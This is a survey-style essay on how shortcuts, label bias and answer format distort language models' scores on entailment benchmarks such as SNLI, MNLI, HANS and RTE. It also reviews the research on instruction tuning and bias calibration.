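In 2018, two groups separately trained classifiers on entailment datasets with the premises removed. Without a premise, the classifiers have nothing to infer from, so they should do no better than the majority baseline.

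Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used fastText, a simple classifier whose only features are single words and pairs of adjacent words. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, against a majority baseline of 34.3%, and 53.9% on matched MNLI, against 35.4%.

They traced the cues to the way people wrote the hypotheses. SNLI's annotators, who worked from image captions, seem to have had a habit for each label. For contradictions, they often used negations such as "nobody", or the word "sleeping", which rules out almost any other activity in a picture. For entailments, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". For neutral sentences, they added details the caption didn't mention, which made these hypotheses longer. The annotation guidelines may have encouraged some of this. Their example paired a caption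 about two dogs running through a field with the entailment "There are animals outdoors", and both "animal" and "outdoors" were strong cues for entailment.

Gururangan and colleagues then called a test pair easy if fastText got it right from the hypothesis alone, and hard otherwise. The best of three full entailment systems scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy pairs and 72.7% on its hard ones. They concluded that such systems rely heavily on cues. But fastText scores zero on the hard pairs by definition, so the 72.7% suggests that the system also made considerable use of the premise.

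Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test with a neural classifier on ten datasets. The classifier beat the majority baseline on six. It reached 69.0% on SNLI, and 66.6% on SciTail against a baseline of 60.0%. On a dataset about the roles that people and things play in an event, it scored 86.6%, while the best published result for systems given both texts was 80.6%. On the other four datasets it matched the majority baseline exactly, because it gave every pair the same label.

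Poliak and colleagues recommend hypothesis-only accuracy as a stricter baseline than the majority label. FLAN's averages of 43.0% on SNLI and 51.1% on matched MNLI are lower than fastText's accuracy without the premises. The comparison is unfair to FLAN in one respect, because fastText had trained on several hundred thousand labelled hypotheses and FLAN had not. Still, a model could score 30 points above chance on SNLI without using the premises.

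ANLI's adversarial examples were an attempt to avoid this. Hypothesis-only models do poorly on the dataset, though better than chance. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) reports that RoBERTa, a language model fine-tuned on ANLI, scored 42.6% on R2 and 41.5% on R3 from hypotheses alone. With the premises, it scored only slightly higher, at 43.3% and 43.0%. Few-shot GPT-3's 40.2% on R3 is above chance, but a model can reach that score without seeing the premise.

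Having a language model write the hypotheses doesn't remove the cues either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that a classifier trained on SNLI's hypotheses scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on hypotheses written by GPT-4.

### Word overlap and the HANS test set

A hypothesis-only classifier can't detect word overlap, which depends on both texts. McCoy and colleagues found that the MNLI training set strongly rewards it. Among pairs where the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, 2,158 are entailments and 261 are not. They built a test set, HANS, around three rules that a model might pick up from such data:

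- Lexical overlap: a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. The rule fails on "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors".
- Subsequence: a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. The rule fails on "The senator near the lawyer danced" and "The lawyer danced".
- Constituent: a premise entails any complete phrase or clause within it. The rule fails on "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" and "The actor slept".

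HANS has 30,000 pairs generated from templates, and the rules give the right label for exactly half of them. McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT. All four were nearly always right when the correct label was entailment, but their accuracy on the remaining pairs was below 10% in most cases.

Results like these average close to 50% over the whole test, the same as guessing, although the models were following a rule quite consistently. Per-class recall shows the imbalance but not its cause. Every HANS pair has full overlap, so a model that follows overlap gives the same answers as one that has collapsed to "entailment". BERT's 84% on MNLI rules out collapse, since a constant answer would get about 35% there.

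Crowd workers averaged 76% on a sample of HANS, so the sentences are somewhat tricky. But the workers were almost as accurate on entailments (75%) as on the other pairs (77%), so this difficulty doesn't explain the pattern.

When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs similar to those in HANS to the MNLI training data, most of the models did very well on HANS, and BERT's MNLI accuracy did not fall. The models were able to learn the distinction, but the original training data had rarely required it. In one run, however, the added data included passive premises that did not entail their hypotheses but left out those that did. BERT then got 0% on the missing type, probably because it had learned to treat any passive premise as a sign of non-entailment.

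### Prior belief and word frequency in large models

BERT and the other models tested on HANS learned their cues from labelled entailment data. Large language models can also learn cues in pretraining. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) studied two such cues in LLaMA 65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 540B, of which only GPT-3.5 was instruction-tuned.

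The first cue is whether the model already treats the hypothesis as true. To measure this, McKenna and colleagues showed each model the hypothesis alone and asked whether it was true, false or unknown. They then tested entailment on Levy/Holt, a dataset of short sentence pairs in which entailment runs in only one direction. For example, "Geysers are common to New Zealand" entails "Geysers are found in New Zealand", but not the reverse. The prompts included four solved examples with explanations, because the models did much worse without them.

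A true hypothesis might also follow from its premise, so a second version of the test replaced the premise's verb phrase at random. For example, the premise might become "George Bush resided in Texas", which doesn't entail the hypothesis "George Bush is a politician from Texas". Nearly every "entailment" answer is then a mistake. GPT-3.5 answered "entailment" on 41.3% of the pairs whose hypothesis it had rated true and on 18.8% of the others, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA and 2.0 for PaLM. About one random premise in ten did entail the hypothesis by accident, which inflates the percentages but doesn't obviously explain the gap.

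Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true barely helped. The two rates fell to 39.0% and 17.6%, leaving the ratio at 2.2.

The other cue is how common the wording is. Specific words tend to be rarer than general ones, and entailment often runs from specific to general, as from "sprint" to "run". A premise with rarer wording than its hypothesis is therefore a weak sign of entailment. McKenna and colleagues estimated frequencies from Google's counts of words in books. They replaced names with placeholders such as "location X", so that remembered facts would help little, and again randomised the premises. The models wrongly answered "entailment" more often when the premise had the rarer wording, by factors of 1.6 for LLaMA, 1.8 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM.

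To measure how much this affects performance, they split the original pairs into those where a cue points to the correct label and those where it points to the wrong one. The scores below summarise precision and recall over all confidence thresholds, rescaled so that random answers get 0 and perfect ones 100.

| Model | Belief agrees with label | Belief opposes label | Frequency agrees | Frequency opposes |
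|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 42.1 | 32.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 53.5 | 43.2 |
| PaLM 540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 63.3 | 53.0 |

LLaMA and GPT-3.5 scored close to random on pairs where belief opposed the label. A single score for the whole test would have hidden this, because belief agreed with the label about as often as it opposed it (947 pairs versus 837 for GPT-3.5). GPT-3.5 relied heavily on belief, even though answering from belief alone would have got only 53% of the test right, compared with 50% for guessing.

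Frequency had a smaller effect, about ten points for each model. The effect of belief also varied between datasets. On RTE-1, the data from the first RTE competition, PaLM dropped only from 87.1 to 83.4, while GPT-3.5 dropped from 84.6 to 47.5.

LLaMA and PaLM show these tendencies without any instruction tuning, so pretraining is the likely source. GPT-3.5's further training evidently did not remove them.

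### Task calibration

Li, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Task Calibration*, gave instruction-tuned models only the premise or only the hypothesis and used the results to correct the models' answers. With one text missing, there is no basis for entailment, so the right answer on a two-label test is always "not entailment". Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 often answered "entailment" anyway on RTE, SciTail and QNLI. On complete SciTail pairs, over 90% of its errors matched the answer it gave to the hypothesis alone. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the model relies too much on one of the texts.

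Label bias could also produce that figure, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a model answers "entailment" to 95% of bare hypotheses, and all its errors on complete pairs are wrong "entailment" answers. About 95% of those errors will match its answers to the bare hypotheses, even if the content of the hypothesis has no influence. It would help to know how often the model's correct answers also match.

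The correction, task calibration, starts from mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let P be the premise, H the hypothesis and Y the label. Li and colleagues take the information that both texts together give about the label, and subtract half of what each gives alone:

I(P,H; Y) − ½ I(P; Y) − ½ I(H; Y)

Each of the three terms compares a label's probability given some text with its overall probability, p(y). The two halves add up to one, so p(y) cancels, and what remains is the average over all pairs and labels of

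log [ p(y | P,H) ÷ √( p(y | P) × p(y | H) ) ]

In that average, each label's term has a weight equal to the probability of the pair times p(y | P,H). For a single pair, the first factor is the same for every label and drops out. Squaring the fraction to get rid of the root only doubles the logarithm. The corrected answer is therefore the label with the highest value of

p(y | P,H) × log [ p(y | P,H)² ÷ ( p(y | P) × p(y | H) ) ]

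For example, suppose a model gives "entailment" a probability of 0.55 with both texts, 0.6 with the premise alone and 0.9 with the hypothesis alone. Its uncorrected answer is "entailment", even though that label is less likely with both texts than with either one alone. With natural logarithms, "entailment" scores −0.32 and "not entailment" scores 0.73, so the corrected answer is "not entailment". The method needs no labelled data, but the model has to run three times on each pair.

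Li and colleagues tested three models on 13 datasets without giving the models solved examples, and task calibration beat the uncorrected model every time. The table gives accuracies on five of the six entailment datasets (the sixth has only 71 pairs). "Best earlier" is the highest score among four older bias corrections, including those of Zhao and colleagues and of Fei and colleagues.

| Model and method | RTE | SciTail | CB | MNLI | QNLI |
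|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 52.7 | 60.0 | 50.0 | about 35 | about 50 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, uncorrected | 74.4 | 60.5 | 60.7 | 66.4 | 74.8 |
| Best earlier | 76.5 | 63.0 | 73.2 | 66.9 | 76.3 |
| Task calibration | 78.0 | 64.3 | 82.1 | 68.1 | 77.8 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, uncorrected | 53.1 | 39.9 | 46.4 | 37.6 | 49.5 |
| Best earlier | 60.6 | 50.9 | 50.0 | 46.8 | 59.1 |
| Task calibration | 57.0 | 63.4 | 55.4 | 45.3 | 64.8 |
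| Phi-3-mini (3.8B), uncorrected | 70.8 | 61.9 | 39.3 | 58.9 | 72.7 |
| Best earlier | 72.2 | 65.9 | 76.8 | 66.8 | 75.0 |
| Task calibration | 73.6 | 64.3 | 83.9 | 59.9 | 78.5 |

Without correction, Llama-2-7B-chat was at or near chance on four of these datasets and well below the majority baseline on SciTail, where its 39.9% is almost exactly what always answering "entailment" would get. Correction raised its QNLI score from 49.5% to 64.8%. QNLI's two labels are about equally common, so that gain can't come from a better match with the label shares. Llama's probabilities must already have held some information about the pairs that its top answers did not show.

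Simple label bias accounts for much of that gain. Batch calibration, which divides each label's probability by its average over the whole test, raised Llama to 59.1% on QNLI without any partial inputs, about 10 of the 15 points. It also did better than task calibration on RTE. The model's outputs on partial inputs reflect its general preference for a label as well as its response to cues. Task calibration therefore removes some of both, so its gains don't show how much the model relied on cues.

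The correction also introduces new errors. Li and colleagues say that it fixed 61% of the original errors on QNLI, and they illustrate their discussion with Phi-3-mini's answers. If the figure is for that model, the fixes would have added almost 17 points to its accuracy. Its accuracy rose by only 5.8 points, so the correction would also have made about 15% of its right answers wrong. On SciTail, all three corrected models still scored below the 66.6% of Poliak and colleagues' hypothesis-only classifier, although that classifier was trained on SciTail.

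### Solvable from part of the text, or solved that way?

A successful hypothesis-only classifier proves that a dataset contains cues, but not that a model given both texts uses them to answer.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on RoBERTa models trained on SNLI. They picked pairs that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, since these are the most likely to contain cues. They then rewrote each premise to change the correct label, leaving the hypothesis as it was. In one pair, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. She is in a green field in the original premise, and the ox carries her through the Sahara in the new one. A model that uses only the hypothesis would keep its old label and be wrong.

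RoBERTa got about 73% of the 300 rewritten SNLI pairs right. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that partial-input success is only a warning that a model might be ignoring the premise. But their results are less uniform than this suggests, since accuracy was 90% when a contradiction became an entailment and only 42% when a neutral pair became one.

RoBERTa does rely on cues in the hypothesis when the premise is uninformative. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) reports that, with uninformative premises, RoBERTa's accuracy was 23.3 points higher on hypotheses from SNLI's easy pairs than on hypotheses from its hard pairs. The two findings are compatible because a model can use the premise when it is informative and guess from the hypothesis when it isn't.

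A hypothesis-only model's failure doesn't show that a dataset is free of shortcuts either. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, made a version of SNLI in which each hypothesis appears three times, once with each label, and the premise is just the name of the label. A hypothesis-only classifier can't beat chance on it, but any model that reads the premise can solve it trivially. On the real SNLI, they gave a hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, so 15% of the supposedly hard pairs could be solved with a word that would be useless to a person.

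Recent work on multiple-choice tests complicates the dispute. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models the answer options without the question. All of them scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a test of school science. The models' written reasoning contained some shallow tricks, such as picking the "messiest" number, but also attempts to work out the missing question. When a model guessed at the question on ARC, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time if it then answered correctly and 9% of the time if it answered wrongly.

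*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts an item as having a shortcut only if models answer it from the options alone and fail to reconstruct the question. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, this cut the share of items with shortcuts from 83% to 6%. Dropping such items from 12 benchmarks left the ranking of ten models unchanged. However, a model that reconstructs a question may be remembering it rather than reasoning, since *BenchMarker* also found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online. The argument also applies only partly to entailment, because a premise can rarely be reconstructed from its hypothesis. A model given only the hypothesis may still know whether it is true, and this kind of knowledge misled GPT-3.5 on Levy/Holt.

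Current models still do surprisingly well with damaged text. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted every noun from entailment pairs and measured how much of each model's above-chance performance survived:

R = 100 × (score without nouns − chance) ÷ (score on full text − chance)

Seven language models that answered without reasoning first kept between 36% and 70% on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Model size made little difference. OLMo 3 kept 68% on MNLI with 7 billion parameters and 70% with 32 billion.

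Deleting nouns also made the models favor one label more heavily, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for label bias where they had the models' probabilities. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the MNLI pairs without nouns, up from 52% with the full text. It kept 49% of its above-chance performance after the correction, compared with 22% by raw accuracy.

Memorization might explain the gap between the datasets, since MNLI is old and widely copied. To check, the experimenters built 368 new pairs from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Some followed MNLI's style, and others avoided its best-known cues. When the nouns were removed, all eight models in the study kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs than on the others. Removing the function words instead, which include many of the cues, reversed the advantage. The models couldn't have memorized these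 new pairs, so cues better explain how they cope with missing nouns. For the reason Srikanth and Rudinger gave, this doesn't show whether the models depend on the same cues when the nouns are present.

The eighth model, Grok 4.7, reasons before it answers, and it kept nearly as much on ANLI (38%) as on MNLI (43%). One such model and 400 pairs per task are too few to conclude that reasoning made the difference.

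## Whether instruction tuning teaches the task or only the form of the answer

Instruction tuning could teach a model which answers are allowed, how often to give each one, or how the two texts determine the answer. Any of these can raise its score. The first two involve no link between the text and the label, so a model that learned only those would have learned less than one that answers from surface cues.

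A model that learned from tuning only to answer "yes" or "no" would score about 50% on RTE, while an untuned model whose replies often contain neither word could score far less. A model might also have learned to favor "yes" because it was the right answer to most of its training questions. The effect of this label bias on accuracy would depend on the share of each label in the test, but macro recall would stay around 50%. A model can reliably exceed that macro recall only if its answers depend on the text.

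Learning the answer format can also reveal an ability the model already had from pretraining. A model that can recognise entailments but replies with a rambling paragraph may get no credit until tuning teaches it to write "yes" or "no". A gain that comes entirely from format therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the skill.

### Stripped definitions, wrong examples and a random guesser

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, studied which parts of an instruction a model uses during tuning. They trained a T5 model with 770 million parameters on 756 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions and tested it on 119 others. Each task comes with a written definition and solved examples.

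They first removed everything from the task definitions except the permitted answers. In one task, the model must choose which of two sentences would make a short story incoherent, and the definition became "Label: 1. Label: 2." For tasks that call for free text, they deleted the definition altogether. Models trained and tested with these stripped versions did almost as well as models with the full definitions. A 3-billion-parameter version of T0 trained on T0's own data gave a similar result, scoring 60.7 overall with stripped prompts and 61.9 with the originals.

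A second experiment kept the definitions but trained the model with examples that gave wrong answers in the right form. With up to 50 training instances per task, this made almost no difference. With 200, the model trained with correct examples did slightly better.

Each experiment left the model another source of information about the task. The prompts with stripped definitions still included two solved examples, and the prompts with wrong examples still included the full definition. So the results show that a model can do without one of these when it has the other, but not that it uses neither. Wrong examples also hurt performance when they appeared in the prompt at test time, mainly on word analogies such as "soda is to can as water is to what?".

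The third comparison was with a baseline that picks one of the permitted labels at random. It averaged 42.6% over the classification tasks. The untuned T5 scored 12.8%, and training on a single instance per task raised that to 43%.

Nearly all of that gain came from giving permitted answers more often. The untuned model gave a permitted answer 27% of the time, and about 47% of those answers were correct. After the light tuning, it gave a permitted answer 97% of the time, and about 44% of those were correct. The untuned model's percentage may be inflated if it gave permitted answers mostly on tasks with few labels, where guesses are more often correct, but there is no sign that tuning made the answers themselves better.

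Accuracy rose with more data, reaching 52% at 200 instances per task, nine points above the guesser's 42.6%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Kung and Peng compared the model only with uniform guessing. In some tasks, some labels are much more common than others, so always giving each task's most common label would also beat 42.6%.

One task in their appendix shows how a model can learn a label's frequency from an instruction. The model must identify what a number in a text refers to, and 94% of the correct answers begin with the label "REFERENCE". The full definition uses that word eight times and each other label at most once. The model trained on full definitions gave "REFERENCE" 55% of the time, compared with 4% for the model trained on stripped definitions. Neither model ever got such an answer completely right, since the label has to be followed by words from the text,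 but the first model scored 33.8 points higher on partial matches.

### A below-chance score that came from format

Kung and Peng also tested T0, the 11-billion-parameter model from 2021, on the same classification tasks. They scored it once with unrestricted output and once with output limited to the permitted labels.

| Model | Permitted answers | Accuracy | Accuracy when limited to permitted labels |
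|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesser | 100% | 42.6% | 42.6% |
| T0, 11B | 64.6% | 34.0% | 51.3% |
| Tuned T5, 770M (10 instances per task) | 96.2% | 44.3% | 47.1% |

When T0 could answer freely, it scored almost nine points below the guesser and ten below the much smaller T5, because over a third of its answers were not permitted labels. When it was restricted to those labels, it scored almost nine points above the guesser and ahead of T5.

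Their results for larger models are also evidence against the idea that tuning teaches only format. LLaMA 7B scored 4.4% before tuning, 59.2% after tuning with full definitions and 56.6% after tuning with stripped ones. Both tuned versions scored at least 14 points above the guesser. The full definitions added less than three points, so most of that lead must come from the training examples or from pretraining.

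### Entailment under misleading instructions

If tuned models make little use of definitions, they should also do well on entailment when the prompt asks for something else. Albert Webson and Ellie Pavlick tested this on RTE in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* They placed different wordings between the premise and the hypothesis and kept "yes" and "no" as the answers. The wordings included proper instructions, instructions for a different task, and irrelevant remarks. Some prompts had no added words.

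T0++, a version of T0 trained on more datasets, scored 78% zero-shot on RTE when the prompt put the question "Are we justified in saying" before the hypothesis. It also scored 78% when the prompt asked whether the text was grammatically correct. All the RTE sentences are grammatical, so a model that followed this instruction would always answer "yes" and score 52.7%. T0++ scored 72% when a remark about the inflections of Middle English replaced the instruction.

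These figures suggest that T0++ follows instructions poorly, but they also contradict the view that tuning taught it only the form of the answer. The tuning data for the T0 models included no entailment datasets. If T0++ had learned only to say "yes" or "no", it would have scored about 50% under every prompt. Instead, its answers depended on the two texts, whichever task the prompt named.

The prompts still had some effect on the models' performance. When Webson and Pavlick trained several models on between 4 and 256 RTE examples, irrelevant remarks worked as well as proper instructions, but prompts with no added words generally did much worse. Swapping the answer words, so that "no" meant entailment, lowered the score of ALBERT, a 235-million-parameter model, by 22 points after 32 examples. In zero-shot tests, T0++ did better on average with proper instructions than with any other kind of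 prompt, whereas the 3-billion-parameter T0 did about as well with misleading ones.

Webson and Pavlick had assumed that people would do badly with irrelevant or misleading prompts. Two years later, *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on paid online participants. Each participant saw one test item before anything else, so that earlier questions could not reveal the task. For the misleading prompts, the experimenters chose pairs where the stated task and entailment had opposite answers, so someone who followed such a prompt would score zero on entailment.

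The table gives the median entailment accuracy across the prompts of each kind. For misleading prompts, low accuracy means the model followed the instruction.

| Prompt | T0++ 11B | Flan-T5 11B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 (June 2023) | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper instruction | 83% | 92% | 83% | 92% | 78% |
| Misleading instruction | 60% | 80% | 60% | 30% | 27% |
| Irrelevant remark | 71% | 54% | 71% | 71% | 76% |
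| No added words | 79% | 50% | 71% | 67% | 73% |

People judged entailment by default when the prompt gave them no other task, so a model's good score after an irrelevant remark isn't evidence that it misreads instructions. The evidence for misreading is stronger with misleading prompts, where T0++, Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 still judged entailment but people mostly didn't. GPT-4 behaved much more like people. But each misleading prompt had only five pairs, so these medians are rough.

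Flan-T5 is the only one of these models known to have been tuned on entailment tasks. It was the most likely to judge entailment when asked for something else, but it fell to about 50% when the prompt asked nothing. Its training may have tied the skill to prompts that look like questions.

In a small pilot with students, Webson and colleagues asked one participant to judge whether sentences were paraphrases but gave feedback based on whether one sentence entailed the other. The participant soon worked out the real task. A model that does well with a misleading prompt when given solved examples may therefore be responding as a sensible person would.

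### Llama 2 with and without entailment in its tuning data

Some tuned models score far above chance on entailment. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, tuned Llama 2 13B on 20,000 examples from 37 of the FLAN tasks. The tuned model scored 74% on matched MNLI, 75% on mismatched MNLI and 81% on SNLI, while the untuned model scored 31% to 34% on all three.

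MNLI and SNLI were both in the tuning data, so the model's scores on them show that it can learn entailment from labelled pairs, as BERT could in 2018. They provide little evidence of how instruction tuning affects performance on an unseen task. The model scored 61.7% on QNLI, which was not in the tuning data.

In a second set of experiments, which gives clearer evidence, Bigoulaeva and colleagues tuned new copies of the model on different selections of tasks. The results are averages over three training runs.

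| Tuning data for Llama 2 13B | MNLI matched | MNLI mismatched | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-generation tasks only | 37.6% | 37.1% | 54.3% |
| All types of task except entailment | 51.2% | 53.1% | 66.3% |
| The same, plus QNLI | 56.5% | 58.4% | 74.4% |
| The same, plus MNLI | 64.8% | 65.0% | 68.0% |

The model scored 51.2% on MNLI without any entailment tasks in its tuning data, about 16 points above the majority baseline. A model that had learned only the permitted answers and their frequencies could not do that. FLAN, with ten times as many parameters, reached an almost identical average on matched MNLI in 2021. The untuned Llama 2 scored 41.5% with solved MNLI examples in its prompt, so tuning on other tasks helped more than the examples did.

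After tuning on text generation alone, two of the three runs scored about 35% on matched MNLI, which is the majority baseline. The useful training seems to have come from other tasks that involve understanding a text and choosing an answer. These tasks may have taught the model a related skill or only brought out one it already had. Adding MNLI itself raised the score by another 12 to 14 points. Bigoulaeva and colleagues tested only two target datasets and did not find the overall trend statistically significant.

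Format was also a problem here. Mistral 7B, tuned on the same 37 tasks, scored only 25.4% on SNLI, although SNLI was in its tuning data. Bigoulaeva and colleagues matched each reply to the most similar permitted answer, but Mistral often added extra text or printed every option with a tick beside its choice. Another copy of Mistral, trained to write sample questions and answers before answering, scored 88.8%.

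Outsiders can't check the tuning data of most commercial models in this way. Of the five small models that Dikaios and colleagues tested in 2026, Gemma 2 9B scored highest on MNLI, at 80.9%, about 11 points below a T5 model in their comparison. Without a list of Gemma's tuning tasks, we can't tell from its score whether it applied a skill learned from other tasks or was tuned on MNLI itself.

### Sensitivity to the wording of instructions

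Tuning on a fixed set of templates can leave a model dependent on their style. Suzuki, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Superfluous Instruction*, added a phrase that doesn't change the task, such as "without generating unrelated text", to the prompts of three models tuned on FLAN templates. They then replaced "text" with nouns typical of the templates, such as "hypotheses" or "summaries".

On MMLU, the four-option knowledge test, the typical nouns cut the average accuracy of the 20-billion-parameter FLAN-UL2 from 53.1% to 33.3%. A 3-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 lost only 1.3 points. The worst noun for FLAN-UL2, "questions", brought its accuracy down to 18%. Suzuki and colleagues counted only exact matches, and a score that far below the 25% expected from guessing suggests that many replies were no longer valid answers.

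The form of the answer matters in newer models too. In *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning*, Gan, Wei and colleagues (2026) put the same content in four forms, including a plain answer and a JSON field. Before any tuning, changing only the form shifted a model's accuracy by an average of 22.5 points across six tasks, and by up to 70 points on a school science test.

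Gan and colleagues found that tuning did not reliably improve a skill across different forms of the same task. In Qwen3.5 and Mistral models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, training on a task could raise accuracy by more than 40 points in the form used for training and by almost nothing in the others. They describe a skill as locked to a form if accuracy rises by at least 10 points in that form and less than a fifth of the gain carries over to the others on average. An entailment skill locked to "yes" and "no" could look like guessing on a test that asks for "A" or "B".

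### Tuned models against their untuned versions

Comparisons with untuned models give mixed results, partly because the two kinds of model respond differently to the same test. Lim and Lim compared pairs of tuned and untuned models on multiple-choice questions whose options had different kinds of labels. Tuning raised average accuracy in nine of ten cases, but it narrowed the gap between the best and worst kinds of label in only five. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), which tested models' knowledge of real-world statistics, found that the tuned model in every pair did at least as well overall as the untuned one. On several tasks, tuning raised the score from zero.

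Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, reached a result less favourable to instruction tuning with 16 models of up to a trillion parameters. On school maths problems without solved examples in the prompt, the untuned Llama 3 70B beat the tuned version by almost 33 points. They counted a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was right, which rewards a model for varying its answers. By that measure, a random guesser would solve 99.97% of three-label entailment questions. They also used different methods to produce the tuned and untuned models' attempts, so training was not the only difference.

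The scores also depended heavily on the program that marked the answers. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the untuned Qwen3 14B led its tuned version by 10.8 points with one marking program and by 0.8 with another. Tuning helped some small models a great deal. Llama 3 3B, for example, rose from 29.0% to 67.2% on the same problems.

### How far the 2023 result applies to current training

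Kung and Peng studied supervised tuning of models with at most 7 billion parameters. Their warning that tuning may raise scores mostly by teaching the answer format still applies to some newer training methods. The stronger claim that tuned models do little more than guess in the right format does not fit the Llama 2 results on MNLI and would be hard to defend for larger models.

Many current models also go through reinforcement learning, in which a program checks the model's answers, mostly in maths and code, and rewards correct ones. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how much of the resulting gain on other subjects comes from format. A marking program often looks for the final answer inside a box command, which is common maths notation. The untuned model may get no credit for writing "The correct answer is B", while the trained model gets credit for putting the same B in a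 box.

Lyu graded the same outputs twice, first with publicly available programs and then with one that accepts a clearly stated answer inside or outside the requested box. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, the average gain from instruction tuning on three multiple-choice tests was 22.5 points with the public programs and 4.0 with the second program. Format accounted for 82% of the gain, or 77% when other language models graded the answers. In a 32-billion-parameter pair, almost none of the gain came from format, because the untuned model already used the box when asked. That pair also had a different training recipe, so model size may not explain the different result.

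Reinforcement learning can raise scores even when the reward is unrelated to the answer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards can't teach a model how to work out the answer to a problem. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes most of the improvement to the model getting used to the prompt template, because the original model did about as well without the template.

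Given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the same model could also complete the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, so it had probably seen many of them before. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo 2 models or made them worse, and Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on a 2025 maths competition. *Checking the Checkers* notes that researchers still disagree about how much memorisation and the details of the training algorithm contributed to these gains.

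## What a near-chance score shows about a model's ability

A model can gain many points just by learning the expected form of answer, so a model that scores near chance may lack only that. The stronger conclusion, that it can't judge entailment, needs an argument with two further premises:

1. The model scored near chance on an entailment test.
2. The prompt and the scoring gave it a fair opportunity to show what it can do.
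3. The test's labels are right.
4. Therefore, the model can't judge entailment.

The idea is that a model that can recognise entailment would beat the baselines on a fair, correctly labelled test. If a model doesn't beat them, it lacks the ability, the test was unfair, or the labels are wrong. Tests have often turned out to be unfair, especially for small models. Many individual pairs are mislabelled, but seldom enough of them to bring a capable model down to chance.

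### How bias correction works

Label bias can make premise 2 fail. A model may assign a higher probability to "entailment" on real entailments than on other pairs, yet answer "entailment" to all of them because its probabilities are so strongly biased toward that label. Bias correction estimates this bias and removes it.

Four methods follow the same rule. For each label y, they take the logarithm of the model's probability for y given the input x, subtract an estimate b(y) of its lean toward y, and choose the label with the highest result:

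log p(y | x) − b(y)

The methods differ in how they estimate b(y). Zhao and colleagues use inputs with nothing in them to judge, as do Fei and colleagues. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) uses the test's own inputs, and *RBCorr* (Om Bhatt and Anna Ivanova, February 2026) uses a small labelled sample.

| Method | Estimate of the lean, b(y) |
|---|---|
| Contextual calibration (Zhao and colleagues) | Log of the probability of y when "N/A" or a similar string replaces the text |
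| Domain-context calibration (Fei and colleagues) | Log of the average probability of y over 20 strings of random words from the test's texts |
| Batch calibration (Zhou and colleagues) | Average log probability of y over the test's inputs |
| RBCorr (Bhatt and Ivanova) | Average log probability of y over 100 or so examples, with equal numbers of each label |

GPT-3 gave the "N/A" film review 61.8% for "Positive" and 38.2% for "Negative", and correcting for these probabilities can change its answer for a real review. Suppose it gives a real review 55% for "Positive" and 45% for "Negative". Subtracting logarithms is the same as dividing probabilities, so the corrected scores are 0.55 ÷ 0.618 = 0.89 for "Positive" and 0.45 ÷ 0.382 = 1.18 for "Negative", which changes the answer to "Negative". This is equivalent to raising the threshold for "Positive" from 50% to 61.8%. For one such prompt,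 Zhao and colleagues found that a threshold of 68% would have given 94% accuracy.

With two labels, moving the threshold doesn't change how the model ranks inputs from least to most positive, so a correction can only bring out information already in the model's probabilities. If those probabilities are unrelated to the labels, expected accuracy on a balanced test stays at chance wherever the threshold is. A clear rise above chance after correction is therefore evidence of some ability. The lack of a rise is weaker evidence of inability, since the model may have problems that a fixed shift can't fix.

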